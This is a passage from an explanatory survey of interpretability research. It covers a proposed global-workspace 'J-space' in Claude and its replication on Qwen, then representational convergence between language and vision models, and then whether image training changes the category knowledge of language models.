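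A large gain could come from a few neurons that respond very strongly. In a separate analysis of the weights, the team found that J-space directions connect to feed-forward neurons more strongly and more broadly than other directions do. Broad connections are closer to what broadcasting requires, although they do not show that every neuron uses the concept.

Among the autoencoder directions, those closest to the J-space had the highest gain. Early in the middle band, their gain was higher than that of the J-lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the J-lens only approximates the directions the model shares between its parts.

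They call the gain a first approximation. The test shows how a feed-forward network responds to the "spider" direction alone. In a real text, the network receives a whole activation, and its response to "spider" may depend on the rest of that activation.

### Copying from position to position

Attention heads have to carry a concept to later positions. To find heads that do this for the J-space, the team calculated what each head would add at a later position if it attended to a J-lens direction at an earlier one. They looked for heads that produced a large output and preserved the word's identity. A head preserves "spider", for example, if its output for the "spider" direction is more similar to that direction than to the directions for other words. The score subtracts the head's result on random directions, so a head that copies all directions equally well gets no credit.

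The team called the top 1% of heads in the middle band "broadcast heads". They repeated the search with other sets of directions, including the J-lens directions after a random rotation, which keeps the angles between the directions the same but points the whole set elsewhere in the residual stream. No heads copied any of the sets unrelated to the J-space nearly as well.

Next, the team set the output of the broadcast heads to zero and repeated the experiment in which the model reports an inserted thought. The team inserts the thought while Claude reads the user's message and Claude names it only in its reply, so attention has to carry it there. The results below compare this ablation with removing equal numbers of random heads from the same layers:

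| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of reporting the inserted word (0.54 with all heads working) | 0.09 | About the same or slightly higher |
| Share of the top 25 words in the readout that remain, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the most likely next word changes | 5% | 2% |

This is the strongest evidence for broadcasting between positions. The team chose the heads by their weights rather than for their effect on reports, and the loss of reports was much larger than the effect on ordinary text. But most of the readout survived, which suggests that the model can carry concepts by other routes or recompute them at each position.

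Butlin and colleagues call the evidence from these heads inconclusive for a different reason. The scores are averages over many words, so a head could score high by copying some parts of the J-space well and ignoring others, or by copying many words imperfectly. Heads that accurately copied nearly all of the J-space would be better evidence of one shared system.

Broadcast heads also differ from the narrow channels that *Talking Heads* (2024), and later Wang, traced between particular heads. An induction head needs only one kind of information, but a broadcast head can carry a wide range of concepts, including some the model may never need.

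Nanda suggests why a model might use both shared forms and private channels. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" and "Chicago" at the word "Jordan", before it has processed the word "sport". Many later computations could use these facts, so it makes sense to store each one in a form they can all read. If only one part of the model uses what another part produces, a shared form has no such advantage and the two can use a private channel.

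Gurnee and colleagues cite two earlier findings that fit this account. The first is that a small number of heads, at similar depths, carry patterns that represent which task a prompt calls for. The second is that a small group of heads in vision-language models controls which part of an image the model attends to and what it reports looking at. Gurnee and colleagues speculate that these heads play a similar role to the broadcast heads in Claude.

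### What the lens favours

Some of this structure could come from the way the J-lens chooses directions. Ostrow and colleagues analysed what happens when researchers average a model's responses over many later positions and many texts, as the lens does. Suppose they make a tiny change along a direction v in a middle layer and measure the response at the last layer. The length of the averaged response is

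‖J v‖ = a × ρ(position) × ρ(context)

Here a is the average size of the individual responses. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The first is high if the response stays the same from one position to the next, and the second is high if it stays the same across texts.

In this small example, each response is a single number:

| | Next position | Position after that | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
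| Text 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Text 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The four responses have an average size of 2.5, ignoring signs. The averages for the two texts have sizes 3 and 1, which average 2, so ρ(position) is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. The average over both texts is 1, so ρ(context) is 1 / 2 = 0.5. The product is 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. If all four responses had been 2.5, the lens would have kept the full 2.5.

The average should therefore favour the topic of a document, because it stays the same for many words. Grammatical category changes from word to word, so the average tends to cancel it out. A rule such as "today is opposite day" can also weaken a direction, because the same information then has a different effect than usual. The J-lens direction for a word is a mixture of the favoured directions, weighted by how much each one raises that word's score.

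Ostrow and colleagues checked the theory on an artificial task with hidden states that move around a ring. Their speed controls how quickly a state's effects change with position. The researchers applied the lens to a small transformer trained on the task and to a mathematically optimal predictor. When they changed the task, the lens's response changed in both as the theory predicted. They also propose a family of related lenses that pick out faster-changing information.

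This makes some of the structural evidence in Claude less surprising. A lens that averages over later positions will tend to select directions with lasting effects, so we should expect some persistence in its readouts. Similarly, the next feed-forward network should often amplify directions more strongly when their effects grow through the layers. Butlin and colleagues raise the related concern that, although the lens is likely to find influential directions, each might have its influence through a different mechanism.

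Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens favours can account for almost none of the variance in a model's activations, or almost all of it. The method therefore does not force the share to be small, so the figure of under 10% reflects a property of Claude. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether the J-space is a global workspace.

### Mixing two countries

To check the boundary at layer 38 without relying on the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model words that were partly one country and partly another. They mixed the starting lists of numbers for the names of two countries, A and B:

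mixed input = (1 − α) × B + α × A

If A is France and B is China, an α of 0.4 gives a token that is 40% France and 60% China. The team put such tokens into sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit", using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and varied α from 0 to 1. At each layer, they then measured where the activation lay on a line between the ones for pure B and pure A:

s(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

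This share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers it followed the mixture, so an input that was 40% France gave a value of roughly 0.4. From about layer 38 it was usually close to either 0 or 1, and it switched suddenly as α passed a threshold. Near the threshold, activations were close to A's in some sentences and to B's in others, with few in between.

The readouts changed at a similar depth. Before layer 38, country names appeared in the J-lens for clear inputs but not for ambiguous ones. By layer 38, one of the two names appeared even for the most ambiguous mixtures.

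This resembles ignition, the abrupt rise in brain activity when a stimulus reaches awareness. A stimulus at the threshold can produce a full response on one trial and hardly any on the next. Dehaene and Naccache had written that Anthropic still needed to demonstrate all-or-none entry. They cite this later experiment as a sign of it.

But the full activation, most of which lies outside the J-space, also settles on one country, though somewhat more slowly, so the switch is not specific to the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues cite Janiak and colleagues, who found that as the input changes gradually, middle-layer activations often stay stable within regions and change sharply at the boundaries between them. The result could therefore reflect a general tendency of trained transformers to settle on one interpretation. The experiment also involves only two candidates for one word, so it does not test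 whether unrelated concepts compete for limited space.

Dehaene and Naccache propose a test in a model that accepts images. Researchers could show it a picture at gradually increasing contrast and check whether the concept enters the J-space suddenly while activity in earlier layers rises smoothly. If so, they could also check whether one concept's presence delays or prevents another's entry. This test would be closer to the experiments on human awareness because a faint picture may leave no reportable concept, whereas an ambiguous country name always resolves into a country.

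### A replication on Qwen

Nanda and two collaborators, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, applied the J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They averaged over 25 passages instead of 1,000. Their results support the idea that a model stores intermediate concepts in a form researchers can read and change, but some of the experiments worked much better than others:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
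| Intermediate concepts in other languages | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Prompts with typing errors | Replicated |
| Swapping an item the model has chosen | Weak positive effect on its report |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Blocks of layers | Similar but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
| Facts that need an unspoken step | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the step |
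| Planning a rhyme, and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

Nanda thinks the failures may be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model. The questions with an unspoken step may also have been too easy. For a simple pair such as France and Paris, a model could represent "French" and "capital city" separately and add them together to get Paris, without first identifying the country and then looking up its capital. In Claude, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, which is evidence that Claude wasn't using this shortcut. Nanda's team could not rule it out in Qwen.

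Nanda is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate concepts, and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He is less sure how it is structured. He finds most of Anthropic's interpretations plausible but suspects that some have other explanations or hold only for certain models. The experiments he lists repeat the division into layers but not the feed-forward gain, the broadcast heads or the mixed countries, so the evidence for broadcasting still comes mainly from Claude.

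Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases, such as "what does it mean". His team also found that these tokens appeared in the readout after ambiguous text, including the line "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break. "Song" or "poem" appeared soon afterwards. The Chinese phrases appeared less often when the text made its genre clear.

The team then subtracted the directions for these phrases while Qwen answered. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally pointed out the pun. After the subtraction, one response listed the health benefits of eggs instead. Across several such prompts, subtracting the phrases made the model less likely to recognise a pun, a rhyme or a request for wordplay. If this result is reliable, a shared concept can influence what kind of processing the model does next, as well as supply content.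 But the test used only two hand-picked prompts of each type. Simply removing the phrases had little effect, and Nanda warns that stronger changes can damage a model in other ways.

### Shared concepts without proven modules

Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown that processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules with specific functions. In the theory, the workspace exists to connect such modules. The J-space could be widely shared even if the rest of the model were a large collection of overlapping circuits.

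Butlin and colleagues separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- *A privileged set.* Some concepts inside the model are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- *A privileged stream.* These concepts also belong to one connected system, with common mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has.
- *A workspace as the theory describes it.* This system also has limited capacity and broadcasts its contents to a set of specialised modules.

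Gurnee and colleagues consider the evidence for a privileged set strong. The evidence for a stream is only suggestive, because a model could have one group of accessible concepts for arithmetic and another for creative writing, with little influence on each other. The J-lens would find both, since both affect what the model says. The swaps in arithmetic show that one concept can determine the next within a calculation, but not that the whole J-space works as a unit. They also say they do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

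The case for the full workspace depends on modules. Han and colleagues found groups of neurons that affect mainly one kind of task, but they studied different models from those in the J-space work and did not test how much information each group receives from the rest. Together, the two lines of research therefore do not yet show a brain-like system of modules joined by a workspace. Researchers could look for such groups and the J-space in the same open model. They could then change a shared concept to see whether several groups respond, and block it to see how much each group can still do alone.

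Without modules, it is also unclear what "global" means. In global workspace theory, a concept in the workspace reaches every module, even if many computations inside a module don't use it. In a transformer, some circuits may neither respond to the J-space nor belong to a larger part that does. Butlin and colleagues still accept the term "global workspace" for what Anthropic found, but consider it meaningfully different from the traditional workspace. They add that the modular picture may be idealised even for the brain.

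Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain's workspace to depend on neurons with long connections between distant regions, whereas the J-space has no units of its own. It consists of directions across the same numbers that carry everything else in the residual stream. The brain also keeps a thought active by sending signals from later areas back to earlier ones, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token.

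They see two ways a transformer could partly make up for this. Successive layers can partly replace repeated processing, as when Claude calculates 21, then 42, then 49. The model can also write down an intermediate result and read it again as part of its input. The written text carries far less information than a full activation, but it lets the model continue reasoning beyond its fixed number of layers.

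None of this settles whether a language model has experiences.

Dehaene and Naccache also suggested a more direct comparison of function, based on experiments in which animals and people learn that one signal predicts another. According to their theory, this learning requires conscious access when there is a gap between the two signals, but not when they overlap. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words between them. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at completing sequences with longer gaps but did not affect those with no gap. If this result holds up, it would suggest that Claude needs the J-space to use the connection across a gap, even though attention could in principle retrieve "violin" from any distance.

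## Whether language and vision models trained apart arrive at similar representations

A language model can learn from text that a wolf is more like a dog than like a lorry, and a model trained only on photographs can learn the same thing from how they look. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that this agreement is part of a general trend in which neural networks, as they improve, represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when they are trained on different data and for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects. Images and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a model has to represent something about that world to explain either of them well.

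Huh and colleagues argue that few representations work well for many tasks at once, and that larger models are more likely to find them. They also prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one image and one description. In that world, certain models that learn which observations occur together learn the same pattern of similarities whether they are trained on images or descriptions. Real images and descriptions do not match one to one, and Huh and colleagues doubt that words can fully convey a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

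### Measuring similarity between models

Researchers cannot compare two models' activations number by number, because the lists may differ in length and the first number in one has no special relation to the first number in the other. They compare which items each model treats as similar instead. Suppose they have four captioned photographs, of a husky, a wolf, a poodle and a lorry. They give the photographs to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and find each item's nearest neighbour, the item with the most similar activation:

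| Item | Nearest photograph | Nearest caption | Same neighbour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | Wolf | Poodle | No |
| Wolf | Husky | Husky | Yes |
| Poodle | Husky | Husky | Yes |
| Lorry | Husky | Husky | Yes |

The husky's nearest neighbour is the wolf in the vision model, because they look alike, and the poodle in the language model, because both are dogs. The other three items have the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the score is 0.75. Unrelated models would score about 0.33, since each item has three possible neighbours. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and found the ten nearest neighbours of each in both models. Their score is the average share of those ten that the two models have in common, and chance is about 0.01.

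Centered kernel alignment (CKA) takes every pair of items into account. Researchers build a table for each model that lists how similar it makes each pair, and adjust the tables so that an item similar to everything does not dominate. If K and L are matching entries in the two adjusted tables, then

CKA = sum of (K × L) / √(sum of K² × sum of L²)

CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In the example, it would also depend on whether the models agree about how different a lorry is from a poodle. Huh and colleagues doubted that comparisons between such different things, like an orange and Bill Gates, matter much. They had also found only a very weak trend using CKA, even between models trained on the same kind of data.

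Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of vision models, as measured by nearest neighbours. But the similarity score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

### How much agreement survives closer tests

Some measures of similarity rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. One such measure, CKA, gives unrelated activations a positive score, which grows as the activation vectors get longer relative to the number of items compared. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models have more chances to score well by luck.

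To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions and repeated the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They took as a threshold the score that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Scores below the threshold count as zero. A score of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40, for instance, becomes 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. Across 204 pairs of models, this correction cut the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation with nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that better models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. They consider this a refinement of the original hypothesis.

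An item's neighbours also depend on what else is in the collection. In the four-photograph example, both models gave the lorry the same neighbour only because nothing else resembled it. In a collection of thousands of vehicles, its neighbour in the vision model might be a lorry photographed from the same angle, while its neighbour in the language model might be a caption that names the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million. The score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while scores for two models of the same kind stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

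The fall disappeared when the team counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. Ten items are about 1% of 1,024, so the original result is evidence that the models share broad categories, but it is little evidence about finer distinctions. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all pairs of images by similarity, vision and language models reached just 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models. Within single categories, however, they reached 77% to 85%, which is somewhat at odds with the team's view that the models disagree mainly about fine detail.

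Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original comparison with 55 language models. Among recent models, higher scores on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer went with closer agreement with vision models, although the trend partly continued for tests closer to ordinary text prediction. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute part of this to the captions, because many Wikipedia captions are short and describe little of what the picture shows. With detailed captions that people had written for the purpose, the correlation between a language model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. Cutting the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly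 with agreement.

Herbst and colleagues' comparisons also help to interpret the 0.16. With better captions, some pairs of separately trained models scored just above 0.3, while two models of the same kind scored about 0.5. The pairs just above 0.3 scored higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, models trained specifically to match images with captions, so a modest score is compatible with a useful correspondence. But Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, as Huh and colleagues had, so their results again support the trend, but only for broad similarities. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by the set of criteria they meet together, rather than by a single score.

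### Comparing directions by what they do

These scores describe how models arrange their inputs. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Ross Murphy and Gabriel Brostow asked whether models also agree on how changes to their activations affect the output. They used the Jacobian lens, which finds the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce a given word.

An image classifier ends in a layer much like a language model's vocabulary, but with a set of weights for each category instead of each word. It multiplies these weights by the final activation to get the category's score. Murphy and Brostow replaced the word weights with these category weights and averaged over 1,000 images instead of passages of text, which gave them one direction per category. The classifiers had learned only a number for each category, so the researchers added the category names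 afterwards to find the matching words.

The two models' directions are in different coordinates, so the next step was to look for a rotation that turns one set into the other. Here is an example with two numbers per direction:

| Concept | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Lorry | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Wolf | (0.8, 0.6) | Not used to find the rotation |

A quarter turn anticlockwise changes (x, y) into (−y, x), which takes A's directions for "dog" and "lorry" to B's. The same turn takes A's direction for "wolf", (0.8, 0.6), to (−0.6, 0.8), so B's direction for "wolf" should be (−0.6, 0.8). If it is, the two models' directions for these words differ only by a rotation. If B's direction is instead (−0.8, 0.6), the prediction is off by about 16 degrees and the models match only approximately.

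A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it works only if both models already arrange their concepts in much the same shape. A general linear map can also stretch and skew the directions, so it can correct for some differences in shape. Murphy and Brostow fitted both kinds of map on one set of words and tested them on another. If the rotation does nearly as well as the general map, the models' directions differ mainly in their coordinates, at least in the part that a linear map can capture.

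### Language models and image classifiers

The study covers 45 open models, including 23 language models from five families with between 160 million and 32 billion parameters. For 1,456 common words, the CKA between language models from different families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in the later layers. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002.

Part of this agreement comes from the output weights, which scored 0.64 on their own. When the researchers kept those weights but reset the layers to random values, the lens still scored 0.57. Removing what statistics about nearby words could explain lowered the score only from 0.78 to 0.72, so such word associations explain little of the agreement here, although they accounted for much of Llama 2's apparent map of the world.

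Nineteen of the other models are vision transformers trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories. Over 161 category names, their directions had an average CKA of 0.34 with those of the language models, less than half the figure between language models. Comparing ordinary activations instead gave 0.37, so selecting directions by their effect did not reveal closer agreement.

To see whether the shared part influences what the models do, Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on more than 580 category names and tested it on 120 others. They excluded close relatives of the test categories from the fitting. They then rotated a language model's direction for a test category and added it to a classifier's activations as it processed photographs. On average, this raised the odds of that category relative to the others about twentyfold, and the odds rose in all 437 pairs of a language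 model and a classifier. In the reverse experiment, a classifier's direction also raised the probability of a word. Rotations fitted on mismatched names had almost no effect.

The borrowed directions were still much weaker than a model's own. On the logarithmic scale that models use for their scores, their effect was 23% as large in classifiers and 20% as large in language models. The best linear map did only slightly better, at 27% and 23%. About two-thirds of the increase in classifiers also went to closely related categories, as if a direction for "poodle" mostly represented "dog". The intended category rose more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. This fits the evidence from nearest neighbours that much of what vision and language models share is coarse.

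Even these classifiers depend partly on language, because their categories come from WordNet, a database of English words, and so divide the photographs as English nouns do. Murphy and Brostow also tested DINOv2 and DINOv3, vision models that learn without labels, adding a simple classifier after training. The models' activations agreed with those of language models, but their J-lens directions agreed less than they did when the researchers reset the vision layers to random values (0.140 against 0.174 on the nearest-neighbour measure). Agreement between J-lens directions may therefore depend on training a whole model to produce categories that people have named.

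The results are also better evidence that the models' representations agree than that this agreement keeps growing as models improve, which the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts. Agreement between language models grew mainly up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off. Directions from language models of 160 million parameters steered the classifiers almost as well as those from models of 32 billion.

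Borrowed directions had much larger effects in Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. The researchers took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only Llama model, rotated it, and added it to one half of an image that showed a dog on each side. Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant in that half and a dog in the other. Across 24 such swaps and four language models, it named the new object only in the correct half in 92% of tests. On whole images, the rotated directions succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 51% for rotated static word vectors. But Qwen3-VL was trained on both images and text, so these results cannot show what models learn when trained separately.

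Murphy and Brostow can only partly explain why a rotation works so well. Most of these models rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to a layer. Later weights could undo the effect of rotating the coordinates before this step, but not the effect of stretching them. This makes the angles between directions a real property of each model. It does not explain why two models should have similar angles, which they leave to future work.

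### What video adds

A photograph can't show whether someone is opening or closing a door, so the researchers applied the lens to eight models that had learned to label video clips with one of 400 numbered actions, such as playing the guitar. They also tested three models on 174 actions in which the order of events matters, such as pushing something from left to right. Shuffling the frames greatly reduced accuracy on the second set but had little effect on the first.

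Rotated directions worked well between video models on both sets. They made the intended action the receiving model's top prediction in 48% to 68% of clips, depending on the group of models, compared with at most 0.2% for rotations fitted on mismatched actions. One of the models is a convolutional network, which has no attention layers, so the result does not depend on both models being transformers. Meta trained another, V-JEPA 2, to predict hidden parts of videos without labels, then added a classifier. V-JEPA 2 agreed with the other video models about as well as they agreed with each other. Its classifier has four attention layers, so the failure of DINOv2 and DINOv3 may be partly due to the much simpler classifier that Murphy and Brostow gave them.

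The comparison between video and language models is narrower. It covers 40 actions from the first set, for which the models do not need the order of the frames, and it uses CKA scores without steering. The agreement was above chance for all 40 pairs of models, but it could come from the objects and settings that go with an action, so it is not evidence that language models represent how events unfold in the way video models do.

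### Similar geometry without communication

The language models and image classifiers were trained separately, without access to each other's activations. They could still arrange concepts similarly because the text and images they learned from reflect the same world.

In the two-number example, A's direction for "dog" is (1, 0). If a researcher added it to B without the rotation, it would push B away from "lorry" and have no effect on "dog". The transfer works only because the researcher supplies the rotation. Within a single model, a high CKA between two groups of neurons also doesn't show that one uses what the other writes, because each might have computed the same thing from the residual stream independently. Only an intervention could show that.

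Parts of a model can also pass information to each other without having similar geometry. Qwen3-VL's language backbone depends on its image encoder's output, yet Murphy and Brostow found no detectable similarity between how the encoder's activations arrange words for objects and how the four language models' activations do. Similar behaviour doesn't require similar geometry either. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which models matched in function but not in their internal representations.

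### What images could still add

If images and text lead to the same representation, then either could help a model find it. Huh and colleagues infer that the best language model should be trained on images too, and they cite OpenAI's report that image training improved GPT-4's performance on text. Koepke and colleagues point out that others have instead concluded that text alone is enough, because every kind of data leads to the same representation. The hypothesis is compatible with both conclusions because it concerns which representation models reach, not how much data they need to reach it. Huh and colleagues suggest that the main benefit of combining images and text could simply be that a model needs fewer examples.

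Agreement scores mostly measure what text and images have in common, and text may already supply that. For example, Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the same arrangement of colours from text as from images, and both resembled human perception. A language model may therefore need no pictures to learn that orange is closer to red than to blue. Images could add details that captions seldom include, such as the exact shade of one sunset, but learning them would not necessarily make the model agree more with a text-only model. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, which found that agreement varies with how much information the two kinds of data share and how much is unique to each.

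A low similarity score may mean that the images contain information the text lacks, or that both models have the same information but organise it differently. Even if the images do contain more, the extra information may not help a model answer questions in words. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare models trained on the same text, with and without images.

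## Text-only tests of models trained with and without images

For many vision-language models, the original text backbone is still available. Researchers can therefore use a matched-pair design, giving the same text questions to the vision-language model and to its original backbone. Neither model receives an image, so a difference in their answers suggests that further training changed the backbone.

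That further training changes at least three things at once. The model learns from pictures, but it also reads new text, such as captions and questions about the pictures, and it goes through more training steps. Suppose a backbone answers 60% of a set of questions correctly and the vision-language model answers 68%. To find out how much of the gain comes from pictures, researchers could train two more copies of the backbone. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

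| Further training | Score | Added by this row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | – |
| More steps on the kind of text it already knew | 61% | Extra steps: 1 point |
| As many steps on captions and questions, without pictures | 66% | New text: 5 points |
| The same captions and questions, with pictures | 68% | Image content: 2 points |

Comparing only the first and last rows would attribute all eight points to the pictures. The third row is an imperfect control, because nobody can answer "What colour is the car?" without the picture, so that copy may learn to guess. Training the extra copies is expensive, and researchers usually compare models that developers have already released.

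Researchers also have to test both models in the same way. In *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026), for example, the researchers took the language part out of each vision-language model, kept its altered weights and ran it as an ordinary language model. They then checked that its outputs on text matched those of the complete model.

### Questions about dogs and mammals

Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, tested knowledge of which categories belong to which larger ones, which pictures might plausibly improve. They started from GQA, a set of questions about photographs, each with a list of its objects and their attributes. A program turned these lists into text descriptions. Where a question mentioned a dog, they replaced "dog" with "canine", "mammal", "vertebrate"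 and "animal" in turn.

One description includes "There is a dog on a yellow surfing board", and the question is "In the scene, are there any mammals?" To answer, a model has to combine the description with the fact that dogs are mammals. Each question has four other versions that name a category that does not fit, such as "fruits", and a model gets credit only if it answers all five correctly. The full set has 29,604 of these five-question groups, or 148,020 questions, covering 1,342 scenes.

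The team used three scores. Suppose a model gets the groups for dogs, canines, mammals and animals right but gets vertebrates wrong. Its overall accuracy is 4 out of 5. Conditional accuracy counts only the substituted questions, and only when the model got the original right, so it is 3 out of 4. Hierarchical consistency requires every group in the chain to be right, so it is 0.

Six of the seven vision-language models did better than their backbones, most clearly Qwen2.5-VL. The exception was LLaVA-1.5. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the improvement, although some of the models had seen GQA in training. The vision-language models answered 89% to 99% of the original questions correctly with the descriptions, but only 49% to 60% without them, where guessing would give 50%.

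A change in the models' tendency to say "no" is harder to rule out. In about 40% of the groups, "no" is the correct answer to all five questions, as when the question asks about a green boat but the boat is white. A model could improve on these groups just by saying "no" more often, although it would lose credit on the others.

Qin and colleagues ran a second test that used invented properties. A typical question is "Given that all birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The last column of the table comes from comparing the models' word representations, as described below.

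| Text backbone | Vision-language model | Backbone's accuracy | Vision-language model's accuracy | Similarity of category structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B Instruct | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Vicuna 7B | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
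| Qwen2 7B | Molmo 7B-D | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Qwen2.5-VL 7B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Five of the seven models improved, by 5 to 24 points, and the other two got slightly worse. LLaVA-1.5 gained the most, although it was the only model that did not beat its backbone on the scene questions. Three of the backbones scored about 0.50, which is what a model would get by always answering "yes" if each question is scored separately. Some of the largest gains may therefore come from learning to handle this type of question. The Molmo comparison is also complicated because Molmo was trained to follow instructions and its Qwen2 backbone was not.

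### Holding knowledge and deploying it

Further training might have improved the models' knowledge of categories, or it might have made them better at using knowledge they already had when a task requires it. For example, a model can correctly classify robins as birds when asked directly, yet fail to apply that information to a scene that contains a robin.

To test for a change in the knowledge itself, Qin and colleagues asked direct questions such as "Is it true that a cat is a feline?" The two models in most pairs did about equally well, except for the two base Llama models. They then compared the models' output weights for a large set of nouns, after applying a transformation that brings out the hierarchy of categories. For each model, they measured the similarity between every pair of nouns. These similarities correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 between the two models in each matched pair. Vision-language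 models and backbones also matched WordNet's hierarchy about equally well, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.43.

In a third test, the team checked whether image training had made the models' input embeddings (the lists of numbers that first represent each word) more similar for word pairs such as "dog" and "mammal", relative to pairs such as "dog" and "fruit". It had not done so in any of the model pairs, and the gap in similarity between the two kinds of word pair was slightly smaller in Qwen2.5-VL than in its backbone.

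The weight comparisons cover only the fixed lists of numbers at a model's input and output, so they would miss changes in how the middle layers represent categories. The direct questions test the whole model, but scores can't improve much if the backbone already answers most of them correctly. The two pairs with the lowest similarity, Qwen2.5 and Molmo, also had the clearest gains on the scene questions. A small change in knowledge may therefore have contributed to those gains, although two pairs are weak evidence.

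To look for a change in deployment, the team recorded activations from the Qwen2.5 pair during the scene questions. They measured how similar the activation at "dog" in the description was to the activation at "mammals" in the question, then subtracted its similarity to the closest of the four wrong categories. At most layers, a larger difference went with more correct answers. This link was often stronger in the vision-language model, and it reversed at some layers of the backbone. The trend was much weaker when the team subtracted the average similarity to the wrong categories instead of the similarity to the closest one.

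They also reduced the activation at the end of each question to two numbers and looked for a line between questions with a fitting category and questions with a wrong one. The line separated the two groups better in the vision-language model. This analysis used only questions whose answer was "no", so the line was not just separating "yes" questions from "no" ones.

These results are correlations from a single pair of models, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no causal evidence. They also note that the vision-language models were trained on more text than their backbones. The study is therefore better evidence that category knowledge stayed much the same than that pictures helped the models use it. Questions about pictures train a model to apply its knowledge to a particular scene, and questions about written descriptions might do the same.

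### Categories whose members look alike

If pictures do contribute, they should help more with categories whose members look alike, such as equines, than with varied ones such as vertebrates, which include both fish and mammals. Qin and colleagues measured visual similarity with Qwen2.5-VL's image encoder and a separate set of photographs. On questions where the vision-language model did better than its backbone, the vision-language model's accuracy rose with visual similarity, with a slope of 0.52 (standard error 0.19). The backbone's slope was 0.23 (standard error 0.17), which is not clearly different from zero. However, the slopes differ by only 0.29, not much more than the uncertainty in the difference. The result is consistent with pictures helping, but it doesn't show that similarity matters more to the vision-language model than to its backbone.

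Another experiment suggests that a model can get its knowledge of categories from text. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to a language model and trained only the connection. They left the larger categories out of this training, so the model might learn to call a picture a dog but never a mammal. It could still name the larger category, which it must have known from text. When the team mismatched pictures and labels, the model could still do this only if the pictures within each category still looked alike.

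### How a flower smells

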